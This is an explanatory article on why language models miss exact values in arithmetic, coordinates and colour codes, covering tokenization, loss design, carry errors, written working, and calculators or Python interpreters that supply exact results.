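# Why language models get exact numbers wrong in arithmetic, geometry and colour, and how computation by tools supplies them

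## How language models read and write numbers, positions and colours

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers a question by continuing the conversation with a likely reply. Many current models, called vision-language models, also take images as input. A model produces the numbers in a reply by the same process as the words. This works well enough for many purposes, but some values, such as an invoice total or the code for a company's brand colour, must be exact. A language model working without tools can come very close to such a value and still miss it. Ordinary software that calculates or measures the value does not have this weakness, so developers connect language models to it.

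### Numbers as tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces such as a word fragment, a punctuation mark or one to three digits. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Writing the number 578 therefore takes one step or three, depending on whether the tokenizer groups digits or separates them.

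Model families split numbers into tokens differently. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma use one token per digit, while Meta's Llama 3 has a single token for any whole number of up to three digits, according to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026). The evidence for Anthropic's Claude models is indirect. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) inferred from the token counts that Anthropic's interface reports that Claude groups digits in threes. A reverse-engineered Claude tokenizer in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses groups of one to three digits.

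Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left (*IGC*, 2025), so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. A token's value therefore depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 123 thousand in 123456 but 1.23 million in 1234567. People avoid this problem by grouping from the right, as in 1,234,567. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to force that grouping on models with three-digit tokens, which improved their arithmetic, though the gap between the two groupings narrowed in larger models.

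Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch on three-digit additions such as 347 + 231 to find out why it matters how numbers are split into tokens. Models that read and wrote single digits learned the task quickly from every random starting point. Those that used one token for each whole number did not learn it reliably, and their best runs got about 85% of sums exactly right. When the input used one scheme and the output the other, the course of training depended on the output format, regardless of the input format.

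The scores of the best runs don't fit that account neatly. Models that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, about the same as the 98.6% for models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. The set-up also favoured writing digit by digit, because the sums were written backwards, units first, so each digit needed only the carry from the column before it. Ordinary text puts the leading digit first. In 347 + 253 = 600, that digit is 6 only because of a carry that starts in the units column, and a model that writes single digits in that order reaches the units two tokens later.

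### What training rewards

Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next in the training text. The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the right token is 318, and a model puts half its probability on 318 and half on 319. Its loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If the model puts the second half on 918 instead, the loss is still 0.69, because it depends only on the probability of the right token. The same problem arises with a tokenizer that uses one token per digit, because 319 and 918 each contain one wrong digit, although 319 is off by 1 and 918 by 600.

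Models learn something about the size of numbers as a by-product of training on text that uses numbers consistently. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average. But Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, point out that a number's tokens don't explicitly represent its value. They propose putting an extra token, computed from that value, before each number.

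Other researchers change the loss. The Number Token Loss, which Zausinger and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a penalty for distance. In the notation of Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, slightly simplified, it is:

loss = −log p(right token) + α × Σ p(v) × |v − right value|

The sum runs over all number tokens v, p(v) is the probability of v among the number tokens, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In the example above, the sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 when the misplaced half of the probability is on 319, and 0.5 × 600 = 300 when it is on 918. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of predicting household economic behaviour, reports that the added term improved numerical predictions and increased computation by about 1%.

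The gains from such losses vary by task. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on open models of 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. On photographs of clocks, the Number Token Loss raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 46% to 69%, and the paper's own distance-aware loss raised it to 74%. On short arithmetic expressions, the Number Token Loss lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 70% to 67%, while the paper's loss raised it to 72%, which still left 28% of the answers wrong.

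Zheng and colleagues argue that rewarding numerical closeness is often wrong, because digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers are labels, and a serial number that is off by one is no better than any other wrong one. Their own loss drops the distance term. Zuo and colleagues concede that, with single-digit tokens, numbers close in value can also differ in every digit. The digit distance between 299 and 300 is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, while the distance between 900 and 300 is only 6.

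### Images as visual tokens

A vision-language model reads an image as visual tokens, each standing for a small square block of pixels. Claude's blocks are 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens, counting partial blocks at the edges as whole ones. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) compared the companies' documentation with the tokens billed for blank images. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 uses blocks 32 pixels wide. Google's Gemini 4 uses about 1,090 visual tokens for an image of any size, so each block covers more pixels in a larger image.

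Each visual token carries information about its place in the grid, but no pixel numbers. A model that finds the place in an image that a description refers to, a task called grounding, usually has to write that place as text, such as "x=523, y=217", an example from *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On a grid of 28-pixel blocks, this point is in the nineteenth column and the eighth row. The block alone leaves 28 possible values for x and 28 for y, so the model must infer the exact position from the contents of the block and its surroundings. It must also have learned from examples which digits go with which block. Wang and colleagues call this mapping implicit and blame it for models' errors on screens larger than those in their training data.

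Some designers give the model special tokens for coordinates, as *GroundingPI* (2026) does, but these do not always help. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) tried 1,000 such tokens, initialised in several ways, and every version did worse than coordinates written in ordinary digits.

Some models can locate a point precisely despite the coarse grid. Shi and colleagues placed a single black dot in an image of 1,600 by 1,000 pixels and asked for its centre. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 24 to 203 pixels, roughly one visual token, while GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 came within about one pixel. But a lone dot on an empty background is an especially easy target, and Anthropic still describes Claude's coordinates as approximate and advises developers to verify them.

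### Coordinates and colour codes

Pixel coordinates count whole pixels from the left and top edges of an image, so y increases downwards, unlike on a school graph. Normalised coordinates use a fixed scale whatever the size of the image, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 999 or 0 to 1000, depending on the model. To convert a value on the 0 to 999 scale into pixels, software divides it by 999 and multiplies by the width or height of the image. On a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, a horizontal value of 500 corresponds to pixel 961. If software treats the 500 as a pixel coordinate, the resulting position is 461 pixels too far to the left. Each step of the scale is 1.92 pixels wide on that screenshot, so whole numbers from 0 to 999 cannot specify every pixel.

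Screens make colours by mixing red, green and blue light, and the RGB system gives each of the three an intensity from 0 to 255. A hex code writes the same three numbers in base 16, with two digits for each. The digits run from 0 to 9 and continue with A for 10 up to F for 15, and the first digit of each pair counts sixteens. The bright blue #1E90FF decodes like this:

- Red is 1E, or 1 × 16 + 14 = 30.
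- Green is 90, or 9 × 16 + 0 = 144.
- Blue is FF, or 15 × 16 + 15 = 255.

The colour is therefore (30, 144, 255). Raising the first digit of the code by one gives #2E90FF and adds 16 to red. Lowering the last digit by one gives #1E90FE and takes 1 from blue, which hardly anyone could see. As with 319 and 918, cross-entropy does not measure this difference. Token boundaries can also split the pairs. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes, so it would split #123456 into 123 and 456, dividing the green pair 34.

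### Tool calls

A tool call lets a model hand part of a task to other software. For the product 347 × 286 it goes as follows, in the scheme that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out:

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and its inputs (multiply, 347, 286).
2. Software outside the model runs the multiplication.
3. The result, 99242, returns as text and joins the conversation.
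4. The model continues from there, and either writes its answer or makes another request.

The model requests a computation, and a separate tool runs it. The tool may be a calculator, a program that enlarges part of an image, or a solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of equations or constraints. In each case, the tool produces the digits of the result by fixed rules, not by next-token prediction. The model still has to supply the right inputs and copy the result correctly. If it requests 268 × 347 instead of 286 × 347, the calculator multiplies correctly but returns 92,996 instead of 99,242.

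Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations. A chatbot's correct answer to a multiplication problem is therefore weak evidence of what the underlying model can do alone.

### Tolerances and sources of error

How exact an answer must be depends on the task. The product of two numbers has one correct value, but a click on a button usually counts if it lands anywhere inside the button. If the button is 80 pixels wide, the click can be almost 40 pixels left or right of its centre. Researchers choose such tolerances, and their choice can change the score substantially. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of 19 vision-language models on screenshots, scores each click by whether it lands inside the target and also by a looser rule that accepts any point within twice the target's diagonal from its centre. The looser rule distinguishes a model that found the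 right icon but narrowly missed it from one that picked a different icon.

Wrong numbers have four main sources, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of error is miscalculation, in which the model has the right numbers and the right operation but writes a wrong result. A calculator removes this error.

When a model's visual input contains too little detail, a calculator can't supply what is missing. Gemini 3.8 lets users choose how many visual tokens represent an image. Shi and colleagues found that it located 44%, 54% and 71% of targets 8 pixels wide at three successively higher token settings.

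Using the wrong unit or coordinate system can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. When the same researchers asked Gemini 4 for pixel coordinates, it gave some answers in pixels and most on the 0 to 1000 scale. Even with their best method of guessing which scale each answer used, they credited the model with only 53% of the symbols on a set of architectural drawings. When they changed the prompt's two sentences about coordinates to ask for the 0 to 1000 scale, the figure rose to 85%. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) reports a similar problem with written options, where a small Qwen model picked locations far less accurately from pixel coordinates than from English phrases.

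A model that sets up the wrong problem computes something other than what the user asked for, such as the price before tax instead of after it. A tool can do harm here by giving an exact-looking answer to the wrong problem. Some evidence suggests that in word problems this failure is less common than arithmetic errors. Dutulescu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cheng and colleagues that separated the two steps and found language models better at formulating a problem than at doing its arithmetic.

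A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these caused it. A click may miss the intended button because the button was too small to make out, because software treated normalised coordinates as pixels, or because the model accurately located the wrong button. Enlarging the image would help with the first problem and converting the coordinates would help with the second, but neither would correct the choice of button.

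## Multiplying whole numbers without a calculator

A typed question such as 34 × 59 states the problem completely, with no image to misread or coordinate system to confuse. A model that gets it wrong has almost always miscalculated, so multiplication is a good way to study miscalculation on its own. Most of the detailed studies use small models that have to answer immediately. Their mistakes help explain how errors arise but don't predict what a current chatbot will get wrong, because the strongest models of late 2026 multiply 20-digit numbers correctly when they can write out their working first.

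### Columns and carries

Long multiplication can go column by column, starting from the right. For 99 × 99:

- In the units column, 9 × 9 = 81. Write 1 and carry 8.
- Two products fall in the tens column, 9 × 9 and 9 × 9, which make 162. The carried 8 brings the total to 170. Write 0 and carry 17.
- In the hundreds column, 9 × 9 = 81, and the carried 17 makes 98. No columns remain, so write 98.

The answer is 9801. In general, number the columns from the right starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Then:

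total of column k = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column on the left. Each digit of the answer therefore depends on the products in its own column and, through the carry, on those in every column to its right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products, and the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, and the fifth depends on thirteen.

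As in addition, a model that writes the leading digit first has to account for carries from the right. In 34 × 59 = 2006, the units column gives 36 and carries 3. That raises the tens column from 47 to 50, so it carries 5 instead of 4. The hundreds column then comes to 20 instead of 19, which changes the first digit of the answer from 1 to 2.

### The mistakes of small models

In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models. The problems ranged from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the model could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps.

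| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

These accuracies overstate the models' ability to multiply, because more than half of the problems involved numbers of at most two digits. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit products right, and Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% of the largest products right. Accuracy also fell as more columns produced a carry. For example, 40 × 22 has no carries, while 99 × 55 has three.

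Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so it usually had the leading digits about right. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits it wrote, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Random guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. For 34 × 59, a typical error of this kind would be 2026 or 1986 instead of 2006, which is also off by about 1%.

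Getting a digit's parity right is not trivial, because it depends on the carry. In 34 × 59, the products in the tens column add up to 47, which is odd, and the carry of 3 from the units brings the total to 50, which is even. If a model's tens digit is wrong but even, and this isn't by chance, the model has kept some information about the carry.

In the units column, 89.8% of the wrong digits had the right parity, but this is weaker evidence because three out of four products are even and the model's units digits also tend to be even. The fair baseline is therefore 79.1%. The pattern changed in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one. Only the largest problems have those columns, so these figures are based on less data.

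The parity effect is absent in Llama and Gemma, whose rates are close to chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may simply be too inaccurate to show it. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B kept the right parity in 91% of its wrong hundreds digits on three-digit products, where it failed about three times out of four. How the models split numbers into tokens doesn't explain the difference either, because Gemma uses single digits, as Qwen does, and Llama showed no effect even when spaces split its numbers the same way. The smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger one but had a much weaker effect. So far the effect has appeared only in Qwen models, and it is strong in only one of them.

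### Numbers as waves

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that the model's layers update in turn. Several groups have looked for the value of a number in these vectors. According to Bolton and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models represent numbers with Fourier features, waves that repeat at fixed intervals.

A wave that repeats every ten steps places the digits around a circle like the hours on a clock. Adding 7 and 5 means turning seven tenths of the way round and then another five tenths, which ends at 2, the last digit of 12. The position on the circle doesn't include the carry, so the model has to represent the size of the number separately, and slower waves do this roughly. Zhou and colleagues found that different parts of the network handled the last digit and the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the combination as a helix,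 which turns and rises as the number grows. They found that models form the helix for a sum from the helices of the two numbers being added.

The fastest wave has a period of two, taking one value for even numbers and the opposite value for odd ones. Bolton and colleagues propose that Qwen represents this signal more reliably than the exact digit. This is plausible because neighbouring digits are only 36 degrees apart on the ten-step circle, while even and odd are at opposite ends of the two-step wave. The same amount of noise is therefore more likely to blur the digit than its parity. But nobody has yet measured this inside the Qwen models, and the waves alone can't be the full explanation. Štefánik and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, found similar waves across model families, yet the errors of the Llama and Gemma models preserved parity no more often than chance would predict.

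Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits, or groups of components that work together, for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in Llama 3 8B, which reads 347 as a single token. Separate circuits would allow a model to get one digit wrong and the others right. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) give a less orderly account, in which language models have no general procedure for carrying and rely on many rough rules, each of which responds to a certain range of inputs. The model answers correctly when enough of these rules support the right answer.

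### Carries as a noisy signal

The most precise account of arithmetic errors so far concerns addition. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B do 10,000 sums, each of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry, rather than computing the carry directly as a whole number.

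In the sum 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to the true carry of 1. A slightly noisy estimate of 1.51 still rounds down to 1. But if the tens digits added up to 19 and the units digits to 5, the potential would be 1.95, and a small upward error would turn the carry into 2 and make the hundreds digit too large by one. Wen and colleagues call this noisy quantisation, since the model turns a noisy continuous signal into a whole number.

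The account predicts that errors will cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number, and they did. The best fit gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05. A potential of 1.51 is then almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, while one of 1.95 is one standard deviation away and would produce a wrong carry about 16% of the time. The fitted curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

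Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal state. The model wrote 86% of digits correctly. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96% correct digits, while combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave only 90.5%, so most of the errors come from the carry. In the second, they pushed the internal state along the direction that seemed to represent the carry, and the digit changed. States near a boundary needed a smaller push than states in the middle.

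Larger models make the same kind of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. In one common error, the close carry, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In another, misalignment, it shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5's errors were mostly misalignments, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits its three-digit tokens.

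The close-carry errors looked largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, so an error rate of 1% per close carry would make about one sum in six wrong.

Bolton and colleagues fitted the noisy-quantisation curve to the two-digit products of Qwen3.5-2B, and it did worse than a flat line, even though multiplication ends in a series of additions. They point out that carry potentials vary far more in multiplication. The potential stays below 3 with three addends but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. The model can also go wrong earlier, in the column sum. Wen's account assumes that the model gets this sum right and errs in the carry, which is reasonable when the sum is 5 + 8 + 2. In 99 × 99, however, the tens column sums to 162, which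 the model first has to calculate from two products.

### Why ordinary training fails on four-digit products

These results all describe models after training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied what goes wrong during training. They trained very small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any working. Each network had two layers, in which components called attention heads bring information from selected earlier tokens to the current one.

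After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, the network got less than 1% of products right, although it got about 81% of the individual digits right. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Going through the training data 60 times did not help, and neither did using a network with twelve layers. The networks made these errors even though they wrote the units digit first and so did not have to predict carries from digits they had not yet written.

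Bai and colleagues conclude that training settled in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves. The middle digits of the answer need the most products at once, but the training objective rewards only correct digits, not correct intermediate products. A single missing product can change the last digit of a column total to almost any other digit, so a network that computes half of the products it needs is probably little more accurate than one that computes none.

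A second network of the same size reached 100% after training with implicit chain of thought, a method from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. At first, the training text for 12 × 34 included the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408, before the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of this working, starting from the left. By the end, only the problem and the answer remained, so the network had to do the working internally.

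One of the training problems, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, illustrates what this network does to find the hundreds digit, which is 9:

1. While it reads the second number, heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits, one from each number, and leave a combination of the two at the current token. At the units digit of 5015, they combine that 5 with the hundreds digit of 8331, a pair whose product is 3 × 5 = 15. At the hundreds digit of 5015, they combine the pairs for 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0.
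2. At the first digit of the answer, they do the same for the pairs that belong to the tens column, 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 1 = 1.
3. When the hundreds digit is due, heads in the second layer go back to these tokens and collect what the first layer left there. The hundreds column has 15 + 3 + 0 = 18. The tens column has 16 and carries 1. The total is 19, so the digit is 9.

The network stores a blend of the vectors for two digits at a token, and later layers can work out the product from that blend. It does not store the numeral 15 anywhere.

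To check that the two networks differed in this respect, the researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and recorded which answer digits this affected. In the successful network, each input digit affected the answer digits that depend on it, but in the failed one, some did not affect the middle digits as they should. The column total, including the carry, was also much easier to read from the successful network's internal state. That network represented the even digits as the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits as the corners of a parallel one. Parity was thus the largest difference between digits, as the Qwen errors would suggest, though these are very different models.

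The last experiment used this diagnosis to repair ordinary training. The researchers kept the two-layer network, gave it no written working at all, and added a second objective, which was to predict the running sum in each column:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted column total − true column total)²

For 99 × 99, the column totals, including carries, are 81, 170 and 98 from right to left. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. With this term added, the network got 99% of four-digit products right.

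A two-layer network can therefore represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training doesn't find the solution, so the failure doesn't prove that transformers cannot multiply. Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly either. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% accuracy.

Putting spaces between digits is a much simpler change that can also make the difference. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit problems, this time with the leading digit first. It got 1% right in a single run with the digits written together, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space between digits. The spaces probably help because each gives the network a position where it has no digit to represent and can prepare the next one. Replacing the internal state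 at a space with one from a problem with a different carry changed the next digit to match in up to 84% of cases.

This network's remaining mistakes were almost all off by one and occurred in the middle columns, where carries are largest. They look more like Wen's addition errors than Qwen's parity errors, so multiplication does not by itself make a model err by even amounts.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distant dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei laid out the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters, or adjustable values, to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network multiplied correctly at every tested length up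 to 4,096. A transformer trained on the same grid failed on numbers longer than those in its training. Wei's setup makes the task much easier, because the grid supplies all the digit products, with those of each column along a diagonal, and the network may take as many steps as it needs. A language model reading 8331 × 5015 has none of these advantages. Wei's result agrees with Bai's that the arithmetic is easy to represent, but it offers no direct remedy for a model that reads text.

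### Writing out the working

The usual remedy is to let the model write down intermediate results, which researchers call chain of thought. For 34 × 59 it might write 34 × 9 = 306, then 34 × 50 = 1700, then 306 + 1700 = 2006. Each result becomes part of the text the model reads, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one step. The network that Satariyan and colleagues trained reached 100% when allowed to do this. Current reasoning models write out these steps before they answer, often where the user can't see them.

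Writing out the working helps only if every step is right. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the open model Qwen3-8B calculating 62 × 79 in a set format. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4340, but added them up to 4858 instead of 4898. Long problems offer many chances for such a slip. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, and a model that got one in a thousand of them wrong would solve only about two-thirds of such problems, even with no errors in the additions.

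*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures how accuracy falls as problems get harder. It scores difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of digits that are not zero. Two three-digit numbers without zeros score 6 × 6 = 36, two four-digit numbers 64 and two five-digit numbers 100. In results from April 2026, accuracy fell to 50% at a score of about 53 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 74 for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. GPT-5.4 therefore got about half the answers right on problems slightly harder than multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros.

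To separate errors in calculation from errors in perception, the same study presented identical problems as typed text, as images and, for some models, as speech. The models recognised the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form but still got the products wrong. For GPT-5.4, replacing typed numerals with a picture of them lowered the 50% point only from 69 to 67. A picture of the numbers written out in words lowered it to 61.

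Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It made no mistakes up to a score of 100 and began making them only at around 360, on ten-digit by ten-digit problems. It also produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour, while they took minutes. This suggests that it did better because it wrote out its working, although it differs from the other models in more than reply length.

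By June 2026 several models could multiply nine-digit numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave many models seven multiplication problems, five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but that comparison is shaky because the programming language used for marking had rounded the reference answer.

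The most recent figures are from October 31, 2026. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave each model 20 multiplication problems at each of several factor lengths. The reasoning models ran at high effort with a limit of 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were exact at each length.

| Model | 4 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
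| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, with working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
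| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are the frontier models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, matched them. Most of the other open models failed mainly by running out of tokens before they finished. Gemma 4 31B instead mostly finished with a wrong answer. The smallest model did worse with working than without it. On two-digit factors, it got 15 of 20 right without working and 3 with it, and all its failures with working were replies that never ended.

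A model that failed on one problem in ten would still get all 20 right about one time in eight, so a perfect score on 20 problems does not show that a model is always right. Of 40 sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, GPT-6.1 Sol got three wrong, Claude Opus 5.5 four and Gemini 4 Argon thirteen. Most of Gemini's failures were unfinished replies. The other two models' wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit, and looked just like correct ones.

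Mohsenvand tested the frontier models only with reasoning switched on. The nearest evidence for how well a recent frontier model multiplies without written working is a more general estimate. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. For frontier models, that task length has doubled roughly once a year. The estimate covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't give the accuracy for products of any particular length.

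To make written working fully reliable, Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, the weakest model in the table, to do arithmetic on an image of squared paper. At each step the model receives a view of three cells and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software moves the view but doesn't compute any digits of the result. Only 2,446 different views can occur, and Mohsenvand checked them all. Each step depends only on the current view, so a model that is right on every view is right on numbers of any length, as long as the software lays out the problem correctly. The trained model correctly answered all 220 problems in the comparison, including the sums.

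Ordinary chain of thought offers no such guarantee. Each step can depend on everything before it, so the number of possible situations has no limit. Mohsenvand proves that a model can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem. The guarantee slows the system down. It takes 56 steps to multiply 74,829 by 6,153, at about a tenth of a second each on a laptop.

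## Writing a program to do the arithmetic

An interpreter is the software that runs programs. Given the line `74829 * 6153`, it returns 460,422,837 in less than a thousandth of a second. Mohsenvand's model takes 56 steps to compute the same product. Whole numbers in the programming language Python can have any number of digits, as *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) notes, so the same approach works for numbers of 1,000 digits.

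With an interpreter, a language model no longer has to calculate. It chooses the formula and fills in the numbers, and the interpreter evaluates the result. Suppose Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and a user asks how much money is left. The model writes a short program:

```
money_initial = 23
bagels = 5
bagel_cost = 3
money_left = money_initial - bagels * bagel_cost
print(money_left)
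```

The interpreter runs the program and returns 8. If Olivia had $7,318,206 instead, only one number in the program would change.

The model writes the program by the same probabilistic process as any other text, so the program can contain mistakes. Some mistakes, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, stop the program and produce an error message, which lets the model try again. But a program with a wrong formula runs normally and returns a wrong number.

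### PAL, Program of Thoughts and Toolformer

Early attempts to connect language models to calculators achieved little. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a calculator improved the accuracy of OpenAI's programming model Codex by only 2.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper's own method, Program-Aided Language Models, improved it by 6.4 points. The prompt gives Codex a few example problems solved by programs, with the final answers left out. Codex then writes a program for each new problem, and Python runs it to get the answer.

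About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the problems hardly test arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. The table shows the share of problems that Codex solved.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written working | 65.6% | 23.1% |
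| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The paper's text gives slightly different GSM-Hard figures, 20.1% for written working and 61.5% for programs. The researchers examined 25 cases and found that in 16 the working was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so Codex had mostly set up the problem the same way and then miscalculated. Python calculates as exactly with seven-digit numbers as with small ones, so something other than arithmetic must have caused the 11-point drop in the last row.

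*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same method in the same month. The method beat written working by about 12% on average across five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of financial questions.

Both methods prompted the model to write a program for every question. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model to decide which tool to call, when to call it, what inputs to send and how to use the result. Its tools included a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. The training needed only a handful of human demonstrations for each tool.

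### The same model with and without an interpreter

Writing a program might help because it leads the model to set out the problem more clearly, or because the interpreter calculates better than the model. To find out, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then work out the output itself, without Python. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% with Python to 23.2% without it.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 kinds of task, from arithmetic and sorting to hard optimisation problems. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in prose and 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves. When Python ran the same programs, the figure rose to 48.8%, so almost all of the gain came from running the code. About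 half the answers were still wrong because the programs themselves failed or computed the wrong thing.

Variable names can affect whether a model writes a correct program, even though Python treats them all alike. When Gao and colleagues replaced names such as "bagel_cost" with single letters, accuracy on word problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%.

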